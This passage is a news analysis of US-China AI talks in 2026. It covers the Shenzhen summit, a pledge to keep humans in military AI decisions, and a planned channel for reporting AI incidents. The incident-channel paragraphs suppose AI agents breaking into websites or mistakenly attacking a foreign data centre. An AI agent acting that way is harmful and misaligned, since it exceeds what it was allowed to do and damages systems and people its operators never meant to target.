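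The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new name, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). Neither account mentions inspections, chip counts or a limit on training.

On 10 November Bessent said the talks in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. Days before the summit, BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

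Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the countries should work together against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not say what they are.

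It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough. The agreement on military decisions could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would be hard to verify because an inspector cannot easily tell from a weapon's software whether an officer will study its recommendations or approve them automatically.

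The incident channel may be more useful, but it needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

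A channel for reporting AI accidents would make it easier for the two governments to tell an accident from sabotage. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese data centre by mistake, Washington could warn Beijing and help stop them. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and that decision would be easier if the two sides had already reported smaller incidents to each other. The channel would do much less to verify a limit on training, because a government hiding a prohibited training run would not report it.

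Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September summit may have achieved close to the most the two countries can manage for now. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which in his view makes cooperation harder. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again.
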